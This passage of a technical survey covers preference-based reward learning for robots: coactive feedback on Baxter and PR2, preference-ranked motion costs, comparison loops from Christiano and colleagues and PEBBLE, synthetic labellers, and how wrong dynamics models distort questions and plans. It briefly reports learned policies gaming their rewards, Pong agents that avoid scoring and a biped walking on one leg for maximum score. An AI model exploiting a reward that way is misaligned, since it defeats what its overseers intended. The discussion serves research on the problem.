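Here d is the score of the preferred option minus the score of the other. Suppose a trainer prefers a foothold on a flat stone, which scores 2.0, to one near an edge, which scores 1.6. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.4, so the loss is 0.6. A gradient step adds a multiple of the difference in features to the weights, which widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the pair no longer changes the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every answer still changes the weights, but by less as the gap grows.

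Comparing single states doesn't show how to trade them off along a route. For example, a robot may be able to reach an excellent foothold only by using two poor ones, and comparing individual footholds doesn't show whether that is better than using three mediocre ones. Wirth and colleagues point out this limitation of short-term state preferences, and say that Zucker's group tried to get around it with an approximate reward.

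The planner also needs the shape of the ground and the robot's position on it. Two other teams working on the same kind of foothold planning scanned the terrain accurately in advance and tracked the robot with motion capture, a system of external cameras. A robot on an unfamiliar hillside wouldn't have an advance scan or external cameras.

LittleDog crossed several types of rough terrain, but Zucker and colleagues attribute its robustness to replanning the full trajectory in real time, with reflexes and feedback control on top, rather than to the accuracy of the original plan. *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, the later journal article by Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011), gives the same account. It also mentions earlier work on planning with pre-recorded robot behaviour, where each recording is evidence that the robot managed the motion once.

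### Improving a proposal a little at a time

A person may know that a path is bad without being able to demonstrate a good one on an arm with seven joints. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) therefore used coactive feedback, in which people only had to improve on the robot's current proposal. The researchers used this feedback to teach Baxter, a two-armed robot, to move items across a grocery checkout. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to household chores with another two-armed robot, the PR2.

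People could give feedback in three ways:

- Re-ranking: the person watches simulated trajectories in order of their current scores and clicks on the first one that is better than the top one.
- Zero-G correction: the person holds Baxter's wrist, which makes the arm feel light, and moves it to a better position at one point on the path.
- Interactive correction: on the PR2, which has no such mode, the person drags a point on the path to a better place on a screen.

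Re-ranking can't help if every trajectory on the list is bad and the list is already in the right order. A correction by hand can introduce a motion the planner hadn't sampled. The planner also has to avoid sampling near-copies of the same path, so Jain and colleagues placed imaginary obstacles in the scene, some on paths the planner had already found.

The score is a weighted sum with two parts. The first part covers the objects that the carried item passes near or above. Each object has yes-or-no labels, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. For every ordered pair of labels, the program learns four weights, one for the distance in each of three directions and one for whether the object lies directly below the carried item. These six labels give 36 ordered pairs and 144 weights. Because the weights are attached to labels, what the program learns about water and a laptop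 can also apply to coffee and a phone. The second part has 75 features, which describe the arm's posture, the item's tilt and shaking, and its distance from surrounding surfaces.

All weights start at zero. If the robot proposes trajectory y and the person improves it to ȳ, the update is

w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

where φ lists the features. This moves the weights in the same direction as a step on the ranking loss above, but without a margin at which it stops.

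In an invented example with two features, the robot carries a bowl of water past a laptop. It proposes a path 0.1 metres from the laptop with a tilt of 0.1, measured as a fraction of a right angle. The person picks a path at 0.4 metres with a tilt of 0.2, so the weights become 0.3 for distance and 0.1 for tilt. The weight on tilt is positive only because the safer path happened to tilt the bowl more. As a result, the robot next proposes a path at 0.5 metres with a tilt of 0.6. The person corrects this to 0.45 metres and 0.1, and the weights become 0.25 and −0.4. The weights now favour paths that stay far from the laptop and keep the bowl level.

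Jain and colleagues prove a limit on the average regret, which is how far the robot's proposals fall short of the best trajectory by the person's own hidden score. After T rounds it is at most

2C‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1 / αT) Σ ξ

C is the maximum length of the feature vector, and w* contains the person's true weights. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the minimum fraction of the available improvement that a correction should achieve on average. If the proposal scores 2 and the best possible trajectory scores 10, then α = 0.25 means the correction scores at least 4 on average. The terms ξ measure how far corrections fall short of this standard. With good corrections, four times as many rounds halve the limit. If the corrections are persistently biased, the second term doesn't shrink with more rounds.

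The proof assumes that the person's score is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Regret also depends only on the planned trajectory, so a perfect plan would have zero regret even if the arm couldn't follow it.

Both papers state in a footnote that the algorithm assumes "complete knowledge of the environment". That includes the objects' properties as well as their shapes and positions. If nobody labels the laptop as electronic, feedback about water and electronics will not protect it. Jain and colleagues suggest that a labelling algorithm could supply the properties in practice. They leave uncertain positions and properties to future work, and note that the guarantees would be different under that uncertainty.

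### What people taught Baxter and the PR2

To test the rankings, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 1,300 trajectories across 16 grocery tasks and 2,100 across 35 household tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the expert rating of the top-ranked trajectory as a fraction of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback on new tasks.

| Method | Grocery | Household |
|---|---|---|
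| Planner with no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats every correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

In the grocery setting, hand-coded rules helped least on tasks with a person nearby, scoring 0.33, against 0.31 for the planner without rules and 0.90 for coactive learning. In the household setting, the rules did worst on tasks where the surrounding objects mattered, such as moving water near a laptop. They scored 0.39 on those tasks, slightly below the 0.43 of the planner without rules. The learner that treated every correction as optimal did poorly because it collected contradictory examples. Coactive learning started out worse than a program trained on the expert ratings but overtook it after about five rounds of feedback.

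In the earlier grocery experiments, Jain and colleagues also tested groups of features separately. They scored 0.86 with only the features for the carried item's tilt and movement, nearly as good as the 0.89 they got with all the features. Most of what the expert cared about was therefore visible in the planned path of one object.

Five people then trained the real Baxter on ten tasks. Each task took about three re-rankings, two zero-G corrections and 5.5 minutes. They relied more on zero-G corrections for the harder tasks. Only two people trained the PR2, because its correction tool required experience with the software. Users also found it harder to correct a path on a screen than to move the arm by hand.

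The evidence for individual preferences is weak. Jain and colleagues report that people's ratings of their own results differed from their ratings of other people's by an average of 0.6 points. But this average ignores the direction of each difference, and two of the five participants rated the others' results higher than their own. The ratings also measure whether people liked the trajectories, not the number of spills or broken eggs.

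### Ranking videos of a wheel change

A weighted sum can't easily express a rule such as "stay at least 15 centimetres from obstacles, but beyond 26 centimetres only speed matters". *Learning Cost Functions For Motion Planning From Human Preferences*, by Gritsenko and Berenson, instead used decision trees, which split the trajectories at thresholds and can treat each group differently. In their task, a simulated PR2 used both arms to take a wheel off a car and put it down.

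The planner, an RRT variant for motions with constraints, produced 32 trajectories. A person watched them in pairs and chose the more appropriate one from each pair. The program used these answers to rank all the trajectories with merge sort, which needs at most 129 comparisons for 32 items, out of 496 possible pairs. Because merge sort treats every answer as correct, a single mistake can put several trajectories in the wrong place.

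The program fits a tree to the finished ranking instead of updating step by step. The tree either predicts a cost between 0 and 1 or sorts the trajectories into four classes. The initial features were duration, distance from obstacles and the length of the wheel's path, but an automatic selection step dropped duration. The distance feature adds up the clearance at every point on the path, so a path with more points can look safer than it is. Like Jain's program, this one needs the robot's shape and a complete map of the obstacles to compute the features, but it doesn't need object labels.

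The tree correctly classified 99.96 per cent of 10,000 artificial examples that followed a rule like the one above. On the human ranking, it correctly classified 90.62 per cent of the trajectories when tested on its own training data. When Gritsenko and Berenson held out each trajectory in turn, accuracy fell to 68.75 per cent, or 22 out of 32. They reported that the errors fell into neighbouring classes, but only eight of the ten did. The tree correctly classified seven of the eight trajectories in each extreme class, but only half of those in the two middle classes.

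This is encouraging for a tree with two features and 32 examples, but the experiment only tested how well the tree predicted the ranking, not whether the planner found better motions with the learned cost. It also didn't use a physical robot.

### Geometry, forces and the early hardware results

Baxter and LittleDog succeeded on hardware years before most preference-based learning left simulation. One explanation is that planning methods need accurate geometry and a controller that can follow a path, and hardly need to predict forces. The torques τ that move an arm satisfy

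τ = M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q) − J(q)ᵀF

M(q)q̈ is the torque needed to accelerate the arm, c covers effects that grow with speed, and g is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. The last term accounts for the force F that the surroundings exert on the hand, with J relating hand movement to joint movement. A planner that works with configurations alone uses none of these terms. The controller handles their effects by measuring the joint angles many times a second and applying torque to reduce any error.

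Suppose the arm holds a carton 0.6 metres from the shoulder, and the carton is half a kilogram heavier than the controller allows for. The extra torque is 0.5 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 2.9 newton-metres. If the controller adds 300 newton-metres for each radian of error, the arm settles about 0.01 radians too low, and the carton hangs 6 millimetres below its planned path. That error hardly matters when the carton passes 5 centimetres above a table, but it would ruin an attempt to fit a peg into a hole with a millimetre to spare.

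The Baxter experiments fit this explanation well. The program computed every feature from the planned path and the map, and the evaluation began only after the robot had grasped the item, when the most delicate contact was over. The controller still needed some knowledge of forces. Zero-G mode, for example, has to calculate the arm's weight to cancel it.

LittleDog fits the explanation less well. A walking robot moves only by pushing on the ground, and a foot can slip on a foothold that looks ideal on the map. Zucker and colleagues' planner included dynamic body motions, and the robot replanned and used reflexes when things went wrong, so accurate geometry was not enough. A better version of the explanation is that early hardware successes came where errors in predicting forces stayed small or left time to correct them. The wheel change was simulated, so it can't confirm either version. Trying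 it on hardware would be an interesting test, because two arms holding one rigid wheel pull against each other if their positions are even slightly off.

### Tasks that need more than geometry

| Task | What the planned path settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a full cup slowly | Tilt, and distance from other objects | Very little |
| Carrying it fast | The same | Whether the liquid spills |
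| Pouring | Position and tilt of the bottle | When the flow starts and where it lands |
| Pushing a box | Where the hand goes | Where the box goes and whether it turns |
| Folding a towel | Where the held corners go | The shape of the rest |

Speed alone can change what a task requires. If a cup of water travels one metre in two seconds, speeding up steadily for half the distance and then slowing down, it accelerates at 1 m/s² and the water surface tilts by about 6 degrees. If the same trip takes one second, the acceleration is four times as high and the surface tilts by about 22 degrees. A rule that only rewards keeping the cup upright gives both motions the same score.

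Pouring is a borderline case, because Jain and colleagues included it among their household activities. Their features describe how the bottle tilts over time, so a person can teach the robot to pour less abruptly. None of the features describes the water, so the program can't distinguish a pour that fills the cup from one that misses it. Even the geometry of soft objects is uncertain, because their shape depends on how the robot holds them. Gritsenko and Berenson mention a mattress as an object a robot can move without taking much care to avoid obstacles. That preference is sensible, but a planner that treats the mattress as a rigid block may reject a doorway the mattress would squeeze through.

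For tasks like these, the planner needs a model of forces, and Liu and colleagues note that in many problems a good dynamics model isn't available and has to be learned from data. Wirth and colleagues warn that planning can exploit small inaccuracies in a model, so a fast swing may score well in the learned model but poorly on the real robot.

The two most common failures on the robot look different. If the controller can't follow the path, the measured joint angles fall behind the planned ones before the arm touches anything, typically at sharp corners or when a motor reaches its limit. Slowing the motion down often fixes this. If an object isn't where the map shows it, the arm follows the plan accurately until it hits the object or closes its gripper on nothing. Slowing down doesn't fix this, though it makes any collision gentler. More preference queries won't fix either problem, because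 the person may have judged the path on the screen correctly.

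## Training on comparisons in a simulator

Running depends on how hard each foot pushes and whether it slips, so a robot can't learn to run from a map of shapes and positions alone. For tasks like this, researchers usually let a policy practise in a physics simulator while people compare short clips of the practice. The learning algorithm is model-free, but it needs a lot of practice, which the simulator provides along with several things that a real robot doesn't.

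### How the loop works

Most of these methods repeat four steps:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator, and the program stores the rollouts.
2. The program cuts short clips from the rollouts and asks a person to compare pairs of them.
3. It uses the answers to fit a reward function, usually a neural network that scores each state and action.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the total predicted reward.

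Step 3 normally uses the Bradley–Terry model and cross-entropy loss. The network can take joint positions, speeds or images directly as input, so nobody has to define features such as stopping distance beforehand. Wirth and colleagues note that this allows more expressive reward functions but requires many preferences.

The person has to keep answering while the policy trains, because early clips show a robot that falls over at once, and comparing two falls reveals little about which running style is better. Christiano and colleagues tried asking all the questions at the start instead. The network then learned only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised this learned reward could behave bizarrely. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

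### Rollouts that nobody judges

Researchers were learning from rollouts and comparisons before they used neural networks for the reward. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a program that keeps a probability distribution over policies instead of rewards. The program assumes the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state.

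To compose a question, the program draws a starting state and two likely policies, runs each policy several times, and measures how far apart the trajectories are. If the policies behave too similarly, it tries another starting state and another pair. A more selective version generates a set of pairs, estimates how much each answer would change the distribution, and asks only about the best pair. To learn from the answers, the program also has to run candidate policies and measure how close they come to the trajectories the person judged.

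Suppose the program tries 50 starting states for one question and runs both policies ten times from each. That makes 1,000 runs, of which the person sees two. According to Wirth and colleagues, the algorithm discards every trajectory it doesn't use in a question. One of the test tasks was riding a simulated bicycle, with runs that lasted a few seconds. At three seconds each, 1,000 runs on a real bicycle would take 50 minutes, plus the time to pick the bicycle up between runs.

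Wilson and colleagues explicitly assume a "strong simulator" that can start from any state. They suggest excluding starting states in which the bicycle has crashed, so the simulator has to place a bicycle upright and already moving, which nobody could do reliably with a real one. In their experiments, a program answered every question by comparing trajectories with a hand-designed target policy. On four benchmark problems, choosing questions actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random.

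Other researchers worked on robots for which no good simulator exists. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, extended their 2011 method for swarms of robots. They considered simulating a swarm too slow and inaccurate, and nobody could write a reward for an individual robot because the desired behaviour was defined for the whole group. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each cluster. For example, a robot might spend 70 per cent of its time driving straight, 20 per cent turning and 10 per cent pressed against a wall. Calculating these fractions requires no knowledge of the dynamics.

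The method still has to run each new policy to find out how it behaves. The policy may be a neural network with thousands of weights, and Akrour and colleagues point out that a small change in the weights can completely change what the robot does. Wirth and colleagues describe the search as an evolutionary strategy that needs many trajectories, with several policy updates before each question. In the 2012 experiments, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent policies, but the only problems tested were two simulated ones, driving a car up a hill and planning cancer treatment. A 2014 version could learn from stored data but needed a large collection of samples beforehand, which the survey calls unrealistic in many scenarios.

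*Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) states that the available methods for continuous control still needed a known or estimated model. Their own method needed neither, and the 2017 survey describes it as an exception among model-free methods because it could reuse old samples.

### Seven hundred answers

Christiano and colleagues applied the loop to eight simulated robotics tasks. With 700 labels, the resulting policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, people's answers ranged from half as useful as error-free synthetic answers to just as useful. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, perhaps because the network also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

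A quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy that acted at random. The program then requested comparisons less and less often, and the rate had halved after 2 million training steps. Short clips made it practical to collect this many comparisons. Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole trajectories, while Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

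The robotics benchmarks are weaker evidence about personal preferences because the people comparing clips had written instructions. For the hopping robot, for example, they were instructed to prefer the one that moved further to the right and to use its height as a tie-breaker. The results therefore show that people can apply a stated rule to short clips. On the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, people were instructed to prefer an upright robot, and their answers worked much better than the synthetic ones.

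Teaching the hopping robot to do backflips was a better test because there was no reward function to copy. It took 900 answers and less than an hour, although the researchers gave the answers themselves.

### PEBBLE: exploring first and reusing experience

The 2017 procedure wastes experience in two ways. A random policy makes a robot twitch on the floor, and people can't easily say which of two such movements is better. The procedure also uses on-policy algorithms, which learn from the latest policy's rollouts and then discard them. Christiano's team chose these algorithms because they work better when the reward function keeps changing.

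Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, addressed both problems. Before anyone answers a question, the policy spends 10,000 steps looking for unfamiliar states. Its reward during this phase is

r = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s is the current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. If that neighbour is 2 units away, the reward is about 0.7, and if it is 0.1 units away, the reward is about −2.3. The policy therefore learns to produce varied motions, which give the person more to compare.

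PEBBLE then uses an off-policy algorithm, which can keep learning from old rollouts. This algorithm trains a second network to predict future reward. Leaving out a term that encourages random exploration, the network's target for a stored step is

target = r(s, a) + γ V(s′)

where s′ is the next state, V is the predicted reward from there onwards, and γ is slightly less than 1. Suppose the reward network once gave a lurching step 0.2 points, but after more answers gives it −0.5. If V is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target should fall from 10.1 to 9.4. If the program keeps the old reward, it continues to train the policy on an opinion that the person's answers have since overturned. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward network changes. The states and actions stay the same, so this requires no new practice.

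On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched an algorithm trained on the true reward, using 1,400 synthetic labels. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with 2,100 labels it did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six manipulation tasks, but with 2,500 to 50,000 labels. A person would take about 56 hours to give 50,000 answers at four seconds each, a speed in the middle of the range Christiano's team measured.

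PEBBLE usually chooses pairs for which the predicted answer is closest to 50–50. In principle this has the same flaw as volume removal, because two identical clips would be an ideal pair. It still beat random selection on a four-legged robot, perhaps because the varied rollouts contained few near-duplicates. Choosing pairs on which several reward networks disagreed also beat random selection on that robot, but neither method made much difference on the two simpler locomotion tasks.

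The researchers also acted as the human trainers, for at most an hour per task. They taught a hopping robot to backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, though in a different set of simulated tasks and with success judged by eye. They taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 answers. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. After 200 human answers, it walked on both legs. A synthetic labeller based on the hand-written reward would not have penalized the one-legged gait.

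### What the simulator supplies

A model-free algorithm doesn't need the equations of motion, but these experiments relied on the simulator for much more than practice:

- Resets: the simulator returns the robot to a standard starting state in an instant. PEBBLE's locomotion episodes lasted about 1,000 steps, so 200,000 steps of practice involve around 200 resets. In the manipulation tasks, the simulator also moved the goal to a random position.
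- Harmless falls: Christiano's team turned off the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell, because the rule gave away information about the task. The robot could then go on thrashing on the floor. On hardware, PEBBLE's search for unfamiliar states might also find the ones that break a joint.
- Speed and copies: the Atari experiments ran 16 games in parallel and got through more than 900 hours of play in about a day.
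- Repetition: PEBBLE's benchmark results are averages over ten complete training runs, each from a fresh start. The results with real people in 2017 came from one run per task.
- Exact state: the program knows the position and speed of every part. Lee and colleagues mention what a real robot may need to measure success, such as accelerometers to detect an opening door, thermal cameras for pouring, or motion capture to track objects.
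- Clips: the simulator can draw any moment from a convenient angle, and the picture always matches the recorded states. With a real robot, someone has to set up cameras and synchronise the video with the sensor data.

Even a perfectly rendered clip leaves out some things that matter on hardware. The standard robotics benchmarks penalise large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. That was sensible for their experiment, but on a real robot a person may approve a gait that overheats the motors, and more comparisons won't reveal the problem unless they also see a torque reading.

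### Synthetic labellers

A simulator can also replace the person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered real human input too slow and expensive for benchmarking algorithms, so they built synthetic labellers that imitate several human weaknesses. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe the labellers' answers with the Bradley–Terry model plus two settings, β and γ:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

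R(A) = Σ γ^(T−i) r(s_i, a_i)

The sum runs over the steps of the clip, and T is the last step. A larger β makes the labeller more consistent. If γ is below 1, the labeller gives more weight to the end of the clip. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip counts about 0.6 per cent as much as the last. The labeller can also skip questions when the clips earn too little reward to be worth comparing, and flip its answer with probability ε.

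If the two clips' totals are 0.6 and −0.4, a labeller with β = 1 chooses the better clip 73 per cent of the time. With β = 5, the figure rises to 99 per cent, or 89 per cent if the labeller also flips one answer in ten. Researchers can use these settings to test how mistakes affect an algorithm. For example, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) used six labelling strategies from B-Pref.

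However, even a synthetic labeller that makes mistakes bases its labels on a known reward, which it calculates from the simulator's states. A real person may care about motor noise, or change her mind after seeing the robot carry something fragile, but someone would have to program a synthetic labeller to imitate either. It also can't label clips of a real robot without sensors that measure everything in its reward function.

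### From steps to robot hours

Papers usually report practice in steps, and the length of a step depends on how often the policy chooses an action. Christiano's robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds and contained 15 to 60 steps, which gives 10 to 40 steps per second. PEBBLE's locomotion clips contained 50 steps, and people saw them as one-second videos, which suggests about 50 steps per second if the videos played at normal speed. The table's practice times for PEBBLE's manipulation tasks are based on an assumed 20 steps per second, and doubling that rate would halve them.

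| Part of training | Steps | Assumed steps per second | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Atari game, whole run | 50 million | 15 | 926 hours |
| 2017, simulated robot, until the rate of questions halves | 2 million | 10 to 40 | 14 to 56 hours |
| PEBBLE, exploration before the first question | 10,000 | 50 | 3 minutes |
| PEBBLE, two simpler locomotion tasks, until the last of 1,400 answers | 190,000 | 50 | 1.1 hours |
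| PEBBLE, four-legged robot, until the last of 1,400 answers | 390,000 | 50 | 2.2 hours |
| PEBBLE, manipulation, until the last of 50,000 answers | 1.9 million | 20 | 26 hours |

The PEBBLE figures come from the number of questions per session and the number of steps between sessions. They are lower limits, because a policy can keep improving after the last answer.

Practice time on the 2017 robotics tasks can also be estimated from the amount of footage. Seven hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 35 minutes. If people judged less than 1 per cent of the practice on these tasks, as the paper reports for its experiments generally, each robot practised for more than 58 hours.

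For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing labelling further would bring diminishing returns. At the same wage, paying someone to watch a real robot for 58 hours would cost about $420, while the 700 answers would cost less than $6. The robot's practice would then be by far the larger expense, even before any repairs, so reducing practice could save more money than reducing labelling.

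PEBBLE's one or two hours of motion look manageable by comparison, but resetting the robot would take longer. The four-legged robot needs about 390 episodes to reach the last question, so if each reset takes a minute, the resets would take 6.5 hours. Lee and colleagues tested this robot with three label budgets and ten runs for each, which would require about 65 hours of motion and 195 hours of resets on hardware. A patient team with a sturdy robot might manage one training run, but probably not the full experiment.

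### Whether model-free methods assume a simulator

Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether model-free methods depend on a simulator. Their related work section agrees with their abstract and divides most earlier research into model-free methods and methods that assume perfectly known dynamics. A simple way to settle the question is to remove the simulator and see what still works.

Without a simulator, Wilson's method stops working, because its questions start from states that nobody can set up on a real machine. The 2017 method and PEBBLE would still run. They need a stream of states and actions and clips to show people, and a robot with a camera can provide both. In the theoretical literature, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly defines preference-based learning as finding a near-optimal policy only by interacting with an environment that gives preference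 feedback. A learner that fits this definition needs no model, but a guarantee about how much interaction it needs doesn't make the interaction safe.

These algorithms don't assume a simulator, but the 2017 method needs one in practice because few teams would let a robot stumble for 58 hours to learn one gait. PEBBLE is borderline on simple locomotion tasks and clearly depends on a simulator for the hardest manipulation tasks. Model-free methods belong with the simulator-dependent methods because they need so much practice, though a more efficient algorithm or a sturdier robot could change that classification.

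### Saving labels and saving steps

Greater efficiency can mean fewer labels from people, fewer steps of practice, or both. Relabelling mainly reduces steps, since it lets PEBBLE learn more from the same rollouts. It also indirectly reduces the number of labels needed, because a policy that improves sooner gives people better clips to judge. Several later methods aimed mostly to reduce the number of labels, including SURF, which lets the program supply some of the labels itself, and RUNE, which steers exploration towards behaviour whose reward is uncertain.

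Metcalf and colleagues tried to learn more from each preference label by also training the reward network to predict the dynamics. Their method, REED, turns each state and action into a list of numbers and trains the network to predict the corresponding list for the next state. A final layer converts the numbers into a reward. Only the preference labels train the reward itself, but every stored step helps train the representation it is computed from. The network can treat two actions with similar outcomes similarly, even when people have judged only one of them.

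This is a learned dynamics model of sorts, but the program doesn't use it to plan or generate motions. All the practice still takes place in the simulator. The researchers also tested an extra training task that used altered images instead of dynamics, and concluded that the improvement came from learning about the dynamics.

The paper reports that, on three locomotion tasks, its method performed as well with 50 labels as existing methods did with 500. Its detailed scores are slightly less impressive. A score of 1 means that a policy did as well, on average over training, as one trained on the true reward.

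| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Simulated cheetah running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The REED figures are for the better of its two versions on each task. REED closes most of the gap, but its average is still below PEBBLE's with 500 labels. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.28 for REED. The score covers all of training and so penalises slow learning, which means the final policies may have been closer in performance than the averages are.

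The saving was much smaller on manipulation. On button pressing, the better version of REED scored 0.49 with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.37 with the same number and 0.66 with 10,000. The other version of REED failed completely on this task and on sweeping an object into a hole. Its representation collapsed, probably because a network can make its predictions correct by turning every state into the same list of numbers. The better version avoids this by also training the network to distinguish the true next state from other states.

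REED clearly saves labels on locomotion, and it may also save simulator steps. Metcalf and colleagues report faster policy learning, meaning a better policy after the same number of steps, but they didn't test whether a robot could manage with a tenth as many. A reward function normally doesn't depend on the dynamics, but REED's representation encodes how the simulator behaves. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the reward estimates could be wrong as well as the policy.

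More recent work links savings in human answers and savings in practice differently. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* trains the reward model on pairs of trajectories that each come with an answer, so a learner that needs fewer pairs saves both labels and practice. PEBBLE needs few answers because its robot practices for hours between questions without being judged, which this scheme doesn't allow. SPLC, the 2026 method for robots in crowds, saves both human answers and new practice, but someone has to collect suitable data and choose the evaluation criteria that replace the person. Choosing those criteria brings back some of the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand.

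## How errors in the model affect the questions, the reward and the behaviour

A program with a wrong model may waste a question, infer the wrong reward or plan behaviour that fails on the robot. These errors can occur separately. For example, a person can teach a robot exactly what she wants by judging motions it could never make, but the robot may still crash because its planner relies on the same wrong model.

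### Braking on a wet road

Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road, where it can brake at no more than 4 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² in the model. The passenger again places weight w on a short stop, as opposed to a gentle one.

A comparison of two feasible stops can now divide the range of weights at 0.615 at most, down from about 0.86, because w/(1 − w) at the dividing point can be no more than 4 × 4/10. For every passenger with a higher weight, the car's best option is to brake at 4 m/s².

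Suppose earlier answers have shown that w is above 0.65. The program has the wrong limit, so it asks the passenger to compare braking at 7.5 and 4 m/s² to find out whether w is above or below 0.75. She can answer from an animation, and her answer correctly narrows the range for w. But the question is wasted, because the car should brake at 4 m/s² either way.

If her weight is 0.75 and the program eventually learns this, the reward is right. The planner then chooses to brake at 5.48 m/s² and predicts a stop in 9.1 metres, but the real car needs 12.5 metres. After 9.1 metres it is still moving at 5.2 m/s. If the program starts braking 10 metres from a parked van, the car hits the van at about 4.5 m/s.

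Under the passenger's cost function, the real stop has a cost of 0.575, only 5 per cent more than the 0.548 the model predicts, and no other deceleration would have had a lower cost on this road. The danger comes entirely from the wrong prediction, since the cost function has no term for hitting a van.

A model can also err in the other direction:

| | Model allows 8 m/s², road allows 4 | Model allows 4 m/s², road allows 8 |
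|---|---|---|
| Questions | Some compare stops the car can't make | None can distinguish between weights above 0.615 |
| Reward | Correct | Correct up to 0.615, unknown above that |
| Plan for w = 0.75 | 5.48 m/s² and 9.1 metres, but the car needs 12.5 | 4 m/s² and 12.5 metres, though she would prefer 5.48 and 9.1 |

The cautious model is safer, but it rules out useful questions. A passenger with w = 0.86 wants to brake at about 7.8 m/s², which has a cost of 0.44. The cautious model gives her a stop with a cost of 0.54, and more questions can't reveal the mistake because the program never shows her a harder stop.

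### When an answer about an impossible motion is valid

A reward normally doesn't depend on the dynamics, so a program that learns a reward can use an answer about a motion the robot can't perform. Wirth and colleagues also describe algorithms that learn no reward and search directly for a policy that makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the rejected one. If the robot can't perform the preferred trajectory, that trajectory has zero probability under every policy, so no policy can satisfy the preference.

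Even for a program that learns a reward, a person's answer is valid only if the display shows everything about the motion that she cares about and her reward depends only on what she is shown.

The first condition fails most clearly for forces. In one simulated task used by Liu and colleagues, a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm. Their synthetic labeller prefers a light touch and reads the force directly from the state, but a person watching an animation would have to guess it. If skin yields by 1 millimetre for every newton, a hand that presses 5 newtons too hard is only 5 millimetres too deep, which is hard to see on a screen. Similarly, someone watching an animated car can see how quickly it stops but can't feel the braking. An ordinary animation also leaves out motor noise and energy use.

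Viewpoint can have a similar effect. A delivery robot that stops 0.4 metres from a person looks much like one that stops at 0.9 metres when both are seen from directly behind. If the rater can't see the difference, her answers are unrelated to the distance and the program learns a weight near zero for it. The planner will then treat the distance as unimportant, although it may be what she cares about most.

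The second condition fails when the person answers a different question from the one on the screen. A passenger who knows that the road is wet may reject the 7.5 m/s² stop because she expects a skid, although the animation shows a clean stop. The program treats her answer as a dislike of hard braking and sets w too low. A related problem arises when the simulation leaves out other people's reactions. In the driving studies described earlier, the other vehicles followed movements fixed in advance, so an animated car could merge into a small gap without making anybody brake. A rater may approve of that merge but object to the real one, in which the driver behind has to swerve.

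When the program's features leave out something that affects the person's reward, wrong dynamics can get into the learned reward. Suppose a person hears a delivery robot as she watches it, but the program records only its speed. Her reward is 2 points per m/s of speed minus 1 point per unit of noise. On carpet, the noise rises by 1 unit for every extra m/s, so the program learns that speed is worth 1 point per m/s. On tiles, the noise rises by 3 units for every extra m/s, so going faster costs her 1 point per m/s. The learned reward has the wrong sign on tiles because it includes the effect of speed on noise on carpet.

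Better displays also can't remove all the ambiguity in a learned reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the ambiguity that remains however much data a program collects. If two reward functions lead to the same preferences over the available trajectories, comparing those trajectories can't distinguish them. A simulator without wheel slip never produces a slide, so comparisons of its trajectories don't determine how the reward should score one. When the real car slides, a weighted sum of a few features may still give a sensible score, but a neural network could give almost any score because its training data contained no slides.

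### Inferring a reward from behaviour when the dynamics are wrong

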